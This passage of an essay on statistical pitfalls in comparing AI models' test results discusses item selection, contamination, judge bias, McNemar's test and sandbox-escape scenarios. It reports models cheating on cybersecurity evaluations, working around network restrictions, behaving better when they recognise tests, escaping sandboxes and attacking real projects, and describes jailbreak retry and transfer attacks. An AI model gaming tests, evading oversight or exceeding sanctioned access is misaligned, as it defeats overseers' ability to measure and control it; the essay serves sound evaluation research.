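Here d(x) is how easy item x is for models in general, and g_A(x), the item-by-model interaction, is how much better or worse the item suits model A. Subtracting model B's score from model A's removes d(x) but leaves g_A(x) − g_B(x). If the evaluator draws items at random from the right pool, this remainder averages to zero and adds only noise. It biases the comparison if the selection method favors items that suit one model.

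R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* describes ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit 898 real software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits of the intended kind, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120. But GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12 on vulnerabilities in operating-system kernels. If the test had contained 4.7 times as many kernel items, with the same success rates, the two models would have tied overall.

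The kernel result may be luck if the two models exploited entirely different kernel vulnerabilities, because equally good models would then split at least as unevenly as 22 to 12 about 12% of the time. If GPT-5.5 exploited the same 12 as Mythos Preview and ten more, luck is a poor explanation. Either way, the overall ranking depends on how many items of each type the test contains. An evaluator can fix the mix in advance to match the intended use and report each type separately, but the separate results have wider intervals because they rest on fewer items.

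### Items chosen because a model failed them

Test designers often drop the items that current models find easy, so that the test has room to measure progress. In the example of a thousand scenarios, model A failed 30 and model B failed 50, including 20 that A also failed. If the designer keeps only the scenarios that A failed, and both models respond the same way again, A fails all 30 and B fails 20, so the safer model looks worse.

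Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this kind of selection with 18 language models and four existing tests. For each test, they trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the items, then removed the items the classifiers usually got right. Filtering with a stronger model left a harder test. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

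Filtering lowered the ranking most for models that came from the same pretrained model as the filter, which usually fell several places and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of that change was probably noise, because the strongest filters compressed most scores on two of the tests into a range of about 10 points.

Filtering also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong official answer, and a model misses 50 of the other 980. If it answers the 20 faulty questions correctly, those are marked wrong too, so it appears to fail 70. In a test made of those 70 questions, 29% of the official answers are wrong, up from 2%. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the items left after filtering were mislabeled, but human annotators agreed less often about those remaining items.

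Recent tests still use this method. According to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), the designers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, removed any question that a leading model answered correctly. In early testing, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%, while later models reached roughly 40% to 50%. The selection rule guarantees low scores for any model used in the filtering, so the rise overstates the progress since then.

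### Does filtering with several models help?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used a panel of five models to filter questions that most people find easy. It kept a question only if at least one of the five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It then built families of four related prompts from these questions, 544 in total.

Choosing test items with a panel of models is fairer to the models on the panel. If the designer of the thousand-scenario test keeps the 60 scenarios that A or B failed, A fails 30 of them and B fails 50. The gap between them stays at 20 failures because the designer dropped only scenarios that both models passed. But if a third model, C, failed 40 of the original thousand, including ten that both A and B passed, the filter removes those ten. C then fails 30 of the remaining scenarios and ties with A, though it failed ten more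 than A on the full test.

Models outside the panel therefore have an advantage. Kelly and colleagues' panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so their test may slightly favor other developers' models and later releases. Randomness in the answers should reduce this advantage. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time still has a 34% chance of at least one error in four tries, so the panel models may usually give correct answers to many of the questions they helped select.

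The panel requires 20 answers for every candidate question, and it doesn't guarantee a better ranking. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested item selection by having different models pick small subsets of existing tests. It measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the subset ranks every pair of models in the same order as the full test. Selection with Qwen3 models gave a tau of 1 on five tests. On the MATH test, selection with Qwen2.5 models gave 0.753 and selection across models gave 0.720. A tau of 0.720 means that about 14% of the pairs changed order.

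Strict panel rules can also leave too few items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares 14 filters on a pool of 500 items, and the narrowest keep too few to estimate item difficulty usefully.

A filter may also fail to remove a flaw that only stronger models exploit. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question, eight times in different orders, and removed the items it got right at least five times. Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

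Ovcharov corrected for habits such as always choosing the first option, then tested 18 models that hadn't been used for the filtering. Four still scored at least 8 points above chance, and the rest scored within about 3 points of chance. So only some models can use the shortcut, and the study doesn't show how much it adds to their scores when they can read the question. Changing the format worked better than filtering. Models scored at chance on a different legal test whose options were only pointers such as "i and iii", but not every question can take that form.

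The alternative is to choose items without using any model's results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) collects 2,876 questions about images, chosen because people can answer them easily. This avoids bias from filtering, but someone has to confirm that people can solve each question, and the designers can't know in advance how many will separate the models. Phang and colleagues offer an easier precaution, which is to avoid judging a filtered test's difficulty by the models used to filter it, although those are often the models people most want to compare.

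There is some reason to expect a varied panel to reveal general weaknesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 24 models attempted 522 tasks that required intuitive judgments about images. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models made the same kind of mistake.

### Items that some models have already seen

Contamination means that test items, or something close to them, were in a model's training data. If a model has seen a share c of the test and passes all of those items, but passes only a share p of new items, contamination raises its score by c(1 − p). A model with a true pass rate of 70% that has seen 10% of the items gains 3 percentage points.

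Equal exposure to the test items can still bias the comparison, because it helps the weaker model more. Suppose two models have true pass rates of 70% and 90%, and both have already seen the same 10% of the items and pass all of them. Their scores rise to 73% and 91%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. The order stays the same here, but it can change when the weaker model has seen more of the test than the stronger one.

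*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) counts test items as predictable if close variants are public, even without an exact copy, or if developers have optimized their models for the test's format or scoring rule. Agents with internet access can also find answers during the test. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, in some cases by looking up answers online. More capable models did not cheat more often, so an evaluator can't predict from a model's general ability how much cheating will distort its score. Cutting off internet access removes the easiest way to find answers, but the institute found that some models worked around network restrictions.

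An evaluator can look for contamination by comparing two models on public and private items of the same kind. The evaluator calculates the gap between the models' scores on each set, then subtracts one gap from the other. This cancels any difference in difficulty between the sets that affects both models equally.

This check needs many items. Kelly and colleagues published about 109 of their 544 prompts (20%). The best models pass about 97% of the prompts, so by Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of this double difference is at least 1.8 points. An unfair advantage on the public prompts would have to be about 3.6 points to be detectable, and probably more because the prompts come in related families.

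Fresh items are the surest remedy, but they are expensive. The Decoder reports that Humanity's Last Exam started with 70,000 questions, of which 13,000 were too hard for the models and 3,000 made it into the first release. Experts received $500 to $5,000 for high-quality contributions. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for new tasks (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

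New items can also bring back the selection problem. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* asks contributors for questions that "today's models still get wrong". If Google adds those questions, the test will be harder for today's models than for later ones that fail different questions. To keep the comparison paired, the evaluator also has to run every older model on the new items, which can't be done for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

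### Using one test for many releases

Reusing a test can favor newer models even if its items never enter the training data. Developers try many versions of a model and keep the highest-scoring ones, some of which were lucky on those items. A newer release may have been through more rounds of this selection than an older one.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why reusing test sets had done so little damage in image recognition. In theory, if developers choose k models without looking at earlier results on n test items, the largest error is around √(log k/n). If they use each result to choose the next model, it can grow to around √(k/n). For 1,000 models and the 50,000 images in the ImageNet test, that is about 1 point in the first case and 14 in the second. But when other researchers created new test images, scores fell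 and the ranking of models changed little.

Mania and colleagues attribute this to the models' similarity. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. A set of images that happens to be easy therefore tends to raise all the scores together, which doesn't affect the ranking.

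At the classifiers' average accuracy of about 76%, this much agreement implies a correlation of roughly 0.6. Suppose 66 equally good models take a test with 500 items. If their results are unrelated, the top model will lead the average by about 4.5 points by luck alone. A correlation of 0.6 reduces that lead to 2.9 points. With the same correlation and 50,000 items, the lead is 0.3 points.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models a developer could test on ImageNet with a 95% chance that every score is within 1 point of its true value. The standard method gives 257,397, and taking similarity into account raises this about fourfold. Both figures assume that the developer chooses the models without using earlier results. If the developer does use them, the guarantee requires further assumptions about how similar the models are.

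Language models probably benefit from similarity too. Wang found that models with similar overall scores tend to pass the same questions, and speculates that this is because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. But this finding doesn't measure overfitting, and many language-model tests have hundreds of items instead of tens of thousands. Similarity also doesn't prevent a biased ranking when only one of the models has memorized the answers.

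Besides replacing the items, a test's owner can limit what developers learn from each attempt. Mania and colleagues describe earlier proposals to add random noise to the reported scores or to reveal only whether a model beat the previous best. Both methods slow overfitting, but they also hide the per-item results that outsiders need to calculate a paired difference.

### Prompts, answer formats and tools

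Wang lists prompt formatting, settings and answer extraction among the possible sources of prediction noise. But if an evaluator uses one format for every item, any advantage that format gives a particular model is a systematic error.

The remedy is to use several wordings and give each one to every model. If the gap between two models typically shifts by 3 points from one wording to another, averaging over nine wordings reduces the typical error to 1 point. This need not take more model runs, because the evaluator can divide 900 items at random into nine groups and use a different wording for each. The evaluator does have to write nine wordings and check that they mean the same thing. The evaluator should also treat each wording as a cluster when calculating the standard error, which will be imprecise with only nine clusters.

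Changing a test's format can change what it measures. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests of bias to ten leading models. The tests consistently showed that the models were biased about gender and occupation, but which model ranked worst varied from test to test. Even the direction of the bias depended on whether the test examined what a model wrote by default or forced it to choose between people.

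The study recommends that regulators who want a ranking require about ten times as many items per test, combine many tests, or rank only models that are far apart. The extra items would cut the standard error by about two thirds, which helps separate similar models within one test, but they won't make a test of default writing agree with a test of forced choices. Combining the two tests addresses that disagreement, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

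The software around a model can have an even larger effect than the wording. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a proprietary setup that rival developers can't access. With the test's standard setup, it scored 62.7%. Comparing the first score with a rival's score on the standard setup could exaggerate GPT-6 Astra's lead, even though the puzzles are the same. But if the standard setup suits the rival, comparing the two models on it could be unfair to GPT-6 Astra.

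In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview used Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the result of 157 to 120 compares two combinations of model and tools. Mythos Preview's lead also shrinks from 37 to 16 (226 against 210) when unintended ways of completing the task count.

An evaluator who wants to compare models at their best can tune the setup separately for each model and then test them all on the same items, as long as the tuning uses different items. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 70% with any of ten setups, and the evaluator tries all ten on the same 1,000 test items and reports the best score. If the results of any two setups have a correlation of 0.5, the reported score will be about 1.6 points too high on average, while the score of a model tested with only one setup won't have this bias.

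Trying ten setups on 200 separate items takes 2,000 runs per model, twice as many as the test itself. The evaluator also has to put similar effort into tuning each model, which is hard to verify when each developer tunes its own.

### Judges with preferences

A shared judge can still favor one model, because language models used as judges may prefer long answers, certain styles or text like their own. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt checked how much such preferences distort rankings. They had five language models judge pairs of answers to test questions with known correct answers, without showing the judges the correct ones, and compared the resulting rankings of 10 to 27 models with rankings by accuracy.

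The rankings were mostly right. On four of the five tests, only 6% to 9% of the model pairs were in the wrong order, and correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own answers made little difference.

But in the 60% of comparisons where both answers were correct or both were wrong, the judges relied on superficial cues. When an answer contained repetitive text, the rate at which they preferred it fell from 0.81 to 0.29. This effect disappeared when only one of the two answers was correct.

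Suppose two models are equally accurate, and correctness can't decide 60% of their comparisons. If the judge likes model A's style and prefers its answer in 60% of those cases, A wins 56% of all comparisons and loses 44%. As models improve, both answers will be correct more often, so style can decide more of the comparisons. Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to questions with verifiable answers, so it may not apply to judging a conversation for deception or manipulation.

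Using several judges reduces the effect of preferences they don't share, but it requires more grading. The three judges in Anthropic's Petri comparison made 1,086 judgments per model. Averaging the judges' scores won't remove a preference they all share, such as one for longer answers. Human grading of a random sample can show whether the judges' errors differ between models, though people have stylistic preferences too.

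### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If it recognizes a share r of the scenarios, fails a share f of those it doesn't recognize and fails a share g of those it does, its measured failure rate is

$$(1-r)f+rg.$$

Suppose two models never fail a scenario they recognize. Model A would fail 12% of the scenarios if it recognized none, but it recognizes half, so its measured failure rate is 6%. Model B would fail 8% if it recognized none, but it recognizes 13%, so its measured rate is 7%. Model A is riskier but ranks as safer, and giving both models the same scenarios doesn't prevent this.

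Models differ in how often they recognize tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed signs of recognizing a test about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than its predecessors did. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

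In the sandbox test described earlier, Mythos 5.2 had the lowest failure rate, 3.1%. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. The table shows how many scenarios Mythos 5.2 would have to recognize as tests for recognition to explain its whole lead over each of the other models. These figures assume that Mythos 5.2 never fails a scenario it recognizes, that the other model recognizes none, and that recognition is unrelated to how tempting a scenario is.

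| Compared with | Measured failure rate | Recognition needed to explain Mythos 5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 85% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 92% |

A small difference in test recognition could therefore reverse the order of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The lead over Mythos 5 is much harder to explain this way, but we can't rule it out from the failure rates alone. Anthropic acknowledges in a 2026 risk report that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

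The evaluator could discard scenarios in which a model voices suspicion, but to keep the comparison paired, a scenario must be dropped for both models if either one does. If one model voices suspicion in 13% of scenarios and the other independently does so in 50%, only about 44% of the scenarios remain. This filter also misses any recognition that a model doesn't express, and the remaining scenarios may differ from the discarded ones in other ways.

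Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead suppress the activity associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases but was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check, and comparing two companies' models would require both to cooperate.

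The other option is to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic has begun basing some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supporting them with realistic infrastructure. These take more work to build, and a company may not want to share its internal transcripts with the outside evaluators who would need them to test a competitor's model.

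## What do shared scenarios show about which model is riskier?

Shared scenarios can show which of two models fails a test more often, but not whether either is safe enough to use. In most safety tests, both models pass nearly every scenario, so their ranking depends on the few discordant items, where one passes and the other fails. The worst kinds of failure may not occur during the test.

### McNemar's exact test

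In the example of a thousand scenarios, models A and B had different outcomes on 40. B failed 30 of these and A failed the other 10. McNemar's exact test uses only these 40 results. If the two models have the same failure rate, each discordant item is like a coin toss between a failure by A and a failure by B. With m discordant items, of which the luckier model failed k, the two-sided p-value is

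$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}\frac{1}{2^m},$$

capped at 1. For m = 40 and k = 10 this is about 0.002, so two equally risky models would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 450 tests.

The other 960 scenarios don't affect the p-value. If the evaluator added 9,000 scenarios that both models pass, p would stay at 0.002, but the estimated difference in failure rates would fall from 2 percentage points to 0.2. The exact 95% interval for B's share of the discordant failures runs from 59% to 87%. With 40 discordant scenarios in the original 1,000, this corresponds to a difference in failure rates of 0.7 to 3.0 points.

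Five discordant items are never enough for significance at the 5% level, because even if one model fails all five, p is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six discordant items, all failed by the same model, p is 0.031.

Forty pairs of transcripts are also few enough to check by hand, and a grading error in them matters more than one in the other pairs. The evaluator should still check a random sample of the other pairs, because a wrong grade can make the models appear to agree when they didn't.

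### The sandbox comparison

In the sandbox test that Help Net Security describes, Mythos 5.2 failed 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 failed 3.3%. With 1,800 scenarios and one run of each, that is about 56 failures against 59, and allowing for rounding in the percentages, the gap is at most five. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if Opus 5.5 failed everything Mythos 5.2 failed, plus those five. Even then p is 0.0625, so no pattern of overlap would make the difference significant. The standard error of 0.1 points given earlier for this case made the gap look almost real, but it relied on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when the models differ on so few scenarios.

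A larger test could. If d is the share of discordant items and δ the true difference, the number of shared scenarios needed for 80% power at the 5% level is about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The table applies this to a difference of 0.2 points.

| Relation between the two models' failures | Scenarios both fail | Discordant items | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 122,000 |
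| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.7% | 3.1% | 61,000 |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 2.9% | 0.6% | 12,000 |
| Mythos 5.2's failures are a subset of Opus 5.5's | 3.1% | 0.2% | 3,900 |

The last row has only about eight discordant items, but the exact test requires hardly more scenarios, about 3,950. This case is still unlikely, because a model that samples its answers at random won't fail exactly the same scenarios twice, and two different models are even less likely to produce nested failures. Unless a difference of two failures per thousand tempting scenarios matters to some decision, it makes more sense to call these models tied than to run tens of thousands of scenarios.

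Pairing doesn't help much with Mythos 5 either, for the opposite reason. It failed 39% of scenarios, so its failures can't have a correlation of more than 0.22 with those of Mythos 5.2, as noted earlier. In general, if one model has a failure rate of p and the other a higher rate of q, the maximum correlation is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}.$$

At best, pairing reduces the standard error from 1.22 points to 1.13, for a gap of 36 points.

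### What counts as a failure

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. It closely resembles the test behind the 3.1% figure, but Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports more than 1,700 scenarios instead of 1,800, so the results may come from different runs.

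According to IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Siren distinguishes three outcomes: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and, most seriously, using it without reasonable authorization. The four most recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but committed the most serious violation in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of that violation was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The recent models also voiced suspicion of a test more often, so part of this improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

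A broad definition of failure makes models easier to compare because it raises failure rates. If each model is tested on separate scenarios, detecting that one fails half as often as another takes about 110 scenarios per model when the rates are 32% and 16%, but about 2,900 when they are 1.6% and 0.8%. But with a broad definition, the evaluator may rank models by fairly harmless behavior. An agent that looks outside its sandbox and then reports the hole has done less harm than one that uses a stolen password. Evaluators can avoid choosing between a broad and a narrow definition by publishing a separate rate for each outcome.

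Treating related scenarios as independent can also exaggerate the evidence. Clubic reports that Siren's scenarios use 26 sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios per sandbox. If the paired differences within a sandbox have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the average difference is 1 + 64 × 0.05 = 4.2 times what it would be if the scenarios were unrelated, and the standard error doubles. In Help Net Security's figures, Sonnet 5.5's rate is 5.1%, 1.8 points above Opus 5.5's. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, that gap is 3.8 standard errors with 1,800 unrelated scenarios, but only 1.8 with this clustering. McNemar's test has the same weakness because it treats discordant items as independent.

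Different tests can also rank the same models differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models tested as agents. But it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Which of the two models is riskier therefore depends on whether the danger comes from users or from the material the agent reads.

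### Failures that never appear

When every model passes every scenario, there are no discordant items to rank the models by. Siren came close to this. IT之家 reports that after Anthropic combined several protective measures, such as stating the sandbox's rules and checking commands before they run, five of the six models had no serious violations and Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.1%. That is one or two failures in 1,700 scenarios, too few to distinguish Mythos 5 from the other five, although it had by far the highest rate without the measures.

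A model that passes every scenario may still have some risk of failing. If its true failure rate is p, it passes all n independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which is the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For 1,700 scenarios, that rate is about 0.18%. Mythos 5.1 took certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, 1,800 runs would have a 16% chance of including at least one such action, and about 30,000 runs would be needed for a 95% chance.

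Tempting scenarios raise the failure rate, so Siren needs only 1,700 of them. But an evaluator has to know what kind of temptation to create. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment had found little misaligned behavior, about as much as in Opus 4.8. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those 43 runs were enough to give a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% for that rate. More scenarios like those in the automated assessment might never have revealed the problem.

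Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such behavior because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. Safety evaluators could therefore look for failures in the transcripts of ability tests, where models have already done a great deal of work under pressure. But if two models attempted different tasks, evaluators can't make a paired comparison between them.

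### A ranking or a fixed limit

A regulator may care more about whether a model's failure rate is below some limit than about which model is safer. Sharing scenarios doesn't help with this, because the variance of one model's estimated failure rate, p(1 − p)/n, has no covariance term. Opus 5.5 failed 3.3% of 1,800 scenarios, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 4.1%. If the limit is 4%, that result is inconclusive.

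Systematic errors that all the models share cancel in a ranking, but not in a comparison with a limit. If tempting scenarios make every model fail 3 percentage points more often than in ordinary use, a model actually 2 points below the limit will appear to be 1 point above it. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates aren't probabilities of misbehavior in real use.

Shared scenarios help a little if the evaluator already knows another model's failure rate very accurately from a much larger test on the same pool. The evaluator can then adjust the new model's estimated rate with the correction that Chick and Inoue use for missing results. This multiplies the estimate's variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results, so a correlation of 0.5 makes the standard error 13% smaller. The correction accounts only for an unlucky sample of scenarios, not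 for unrealistic ones.

Developers also use comparisons to argue that a new model is acceptable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that Anthropic presents the alignment risk of a new model as a change from earlier ones, and worries that an old argument could persist this way as each small change gets dismissed. With 1,800 shared scenarios, failure rates near 3% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage points. A test would have only about a 16% chance of detecting an increase of that size. Ten such increases would raise the failure rate from 3% to 7%, yet each release might pass as no worse than the last. Comparing every new model with a fixed older model, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the cumulative increase.

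thezvi also gives an example of a limit that no ranking could settle. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its AI research. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated the actual speedup at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That estimate involved an internal model similar in ability to Mythos 5.2. It is easy to establish that Mythos 5.2 is more capable than the models before it, but this doesn't tell anyone which side of 2 the speedup is on.

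Judging absolute risk also requires evidence from outside the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. Some are about the models' behavior, and others are about whether monitoring would limit the harm and whether the company has considered the right threats.

### Attack success rates

Many safety comparisons use attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a model to do something it shouldn't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these comparisons often don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures those quantities accurately.

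Giving attacks different numbers of tries per request can violate the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one against the same model. But the new attack generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising, while the older one generated a single final response. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When they repeated 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, a Llama 2 model complied at least once with 83% of them.

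Allowing more tries per request can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each try. On the first try, B complies a quarter as often as A. After 50 tries at each request, A has still complied with 20% of them and B with about 92%, so B is riskier if an attacker can retry freely. Testing both models on the same requests makes the comparison more precise at either number of tries, but it doesn't show which number is relevant.

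Grading errors can violate the second condition. If α is a model's true failure rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge detects and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly counts as failures. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet one measured rate is 46% and the other 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and falsely flags 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model.

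False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of one model's safe responses and 3% of the other's. The measured rates are 1.9% and 3.9%, so the second model looks twice as risky. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case, an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful behavior but rarely made that mistake with other models. If humans grade a sample of each model's responses, the evaluator can estimate both error rates and solve the formula for α, but estimating a very small FPR takes a large sample.

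The requests may also be a poor measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one published set. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly permitted in two. Answering the permitted requests is useful, but it raises a model's attack success rate.

### Attacks tuned to one model

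Many attackers adjust a prompt's wording until it works on a particular model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the model under test, from transfer attacks, which the attacker develops on another model. If an attacker develops prompts on model A and testers then give the same prompts to models A and B, the prompts are direct attacks on A but transfer attacks on B. B may then look safer only because nobody adapted the prompts to it. Choosing test items because one model failed them creates a similar bias.

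One remedy is to develop the attacks on a third model, so that they are transfer attacks on both models being compared. This suits an evaluator who expects attackers to reuse published prompts. However, one of the two models may resemble the third more closely than the other does. A model that resists transfer attacks may also fail quickly against a determined attacker.

The other remedy is to start from the same harmful requests and give the attacker equal time and computation to tune a separate attack for each model. The prompts differ, but the comparison is still paired because each request produces a success or failure for both models. An evaluator can count discordant requests and apply McNemar's test as before. The two models' results will probably be less correlated than with identical prompts, so the test needs more requests, and tuning every attack separately takes more time and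 computation. This comparison is usually more relevant to a developer deciding whether a model can withstand attackers who have access to it.

### Audits that adapt to each model

Automated audits raise a similar problem because the auditor reacts to each model, so two models share only the auditor's instructions and perhaps the opening message. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview included 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios.

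Sharing only the start still gives an unbiased comparison of how the models fare against that auditor, but pairing removes less noise. If the scenario accounts for 20% of the variance in a session's score, the correlation between two models' scores can't exceed 0.2, and pairing reduces the standard error by at most 11%. Averaging two sessions per scenario raises this maximum to 18%, because the scenario then accounts for a third of the variance.

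An adaptive auditor can find weaknesses that a fixed script would miss. But if it stops early with a model that refuses and continues with one that cooperates, the second model has more opportunities to fail. The evaluator can reduce this problem by fixing the number of turns or reporting the failure rate after each turn.

Researchers can keep much more of a conversation the same across models by copying a transcript up to some point and letting each model continue from there. Anthropic did this with a run in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the UK institute's test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Because every model faced the same history, the gap is hard to attribute to luck earlier in the run.

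The replays don't measure how often each model would get into that situation on its own. A model that reaches such a point in 5% of runs and attacks in 83% of those cases has an overall attack rate of about 4%, while one that reaches it in 40% of runs and attacks in 13% of those cases has a rate of about 5%. The replay also started from a transcript in which Mythos 5 was already known to have attacked, which biases the comparison against it. Starting from several models' transcripts, including runs that ended safely, would make the comparison fairer.

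### What to publish

As with tests of ability, the evaluator should publish each model's result on every scenario. For five models and 1,800 scenarios, that means a table of 9,000 passes and failures. If the scenarios must stay secret, the table can use anonymous labels, as long as it marks which scenarios share a template or sandbox. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can publish four counts for each pair of models: both fail, both pass, only the first fails, and only the second fails.

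The table should list every repeated run with its seed and show which seeds the models shared. For attacks, readers also need the number of tries, the rule for combining their results, and which model the attacker developed the prompts on. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success are often ambiguous, and that problems often can't be corrected later without very detailed logs. They also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

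Detailed results would also help readers judge the effect of test recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the Mythos 5.2 system card for providing little or no estimate of how recognizing a test changes the model's behavior. Recognition influenced a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. If the published table marked such transcripts, readers could at least compare their failure rate with that of the others, although the two groups of scenarios might differ in other ways.

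The evaluator should explain how the scenarios were chosen, including which models' failures influenced the choice. The evaluator should also report a paired interval for each difference in failure rate between models, for readers choosing between them, and a separate interval for each model's failure rate, for readers checking a model against a limit.
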